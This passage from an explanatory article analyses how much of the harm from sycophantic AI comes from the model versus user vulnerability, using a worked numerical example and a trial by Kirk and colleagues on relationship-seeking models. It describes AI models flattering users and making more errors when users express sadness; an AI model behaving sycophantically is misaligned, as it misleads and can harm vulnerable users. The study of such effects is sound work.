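| 990,000 stable users | 19,800 | 9,900 |
| Everyone | 21,000 | 10,100 |

Making the model candid prevents 10,900 cases. Somehow making every vulnerable user stable, while keeping the sycophantic model, prevents only 1,000. For a company, the model matters far more. For a psychiatrist with one vulnerable patient, a change in either reduces the risk by the same 10 points. (Most of the prevented cases are among stable users only because the example gives them a 1% risk from sycophancy. For delusions, the true figure may be close to zero, and nearly all the benefit would then go to vulnerable people.)

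The answer also depends on what varies in a study. If everyone in a survey uses the same sycophantic model, harm will be six times as common among vulnerable people, but the model will explain none of that difference. If an experiment gives different models to stable volunteers, all the systematic differences will come from the model. This may be partly why surveys of users tend to emphasize loneliness, motives and trust, while experiments on models tend to emphasize design.

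### Do real effects combine like this?

No study has randomly assigned stable and vulnerable people to candid or sycophantic models and then counted cases of serious harm. Ethics committees would be right to object to giving vulnerable people sycophantic models in such an experiment.

Kirk and colleagues' trial gives a hint about milder outcomes. They estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less, an increase of about 4.3 percentage points. Discussing emotional topics instead of political ones had the same effect. Adding the two effects gives about 8.7 points, close to the researchers' estimate of 9.1 points, or one extra person in 11, for both together. There was therefore little sign of an interaction between model type and topic.

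That result may not apply to people in crisis. The participants were a cross-section of British adults talking for a few minutes a day, and discussing an emotional topic does not make someone vulnerable. Warmth training did increase models' errors more when users expressed sadness, but that is an interaction between the model and the message. It doesn't show whether those users are also more likely to believe a wrong answer and act on it, which would add to the harm.
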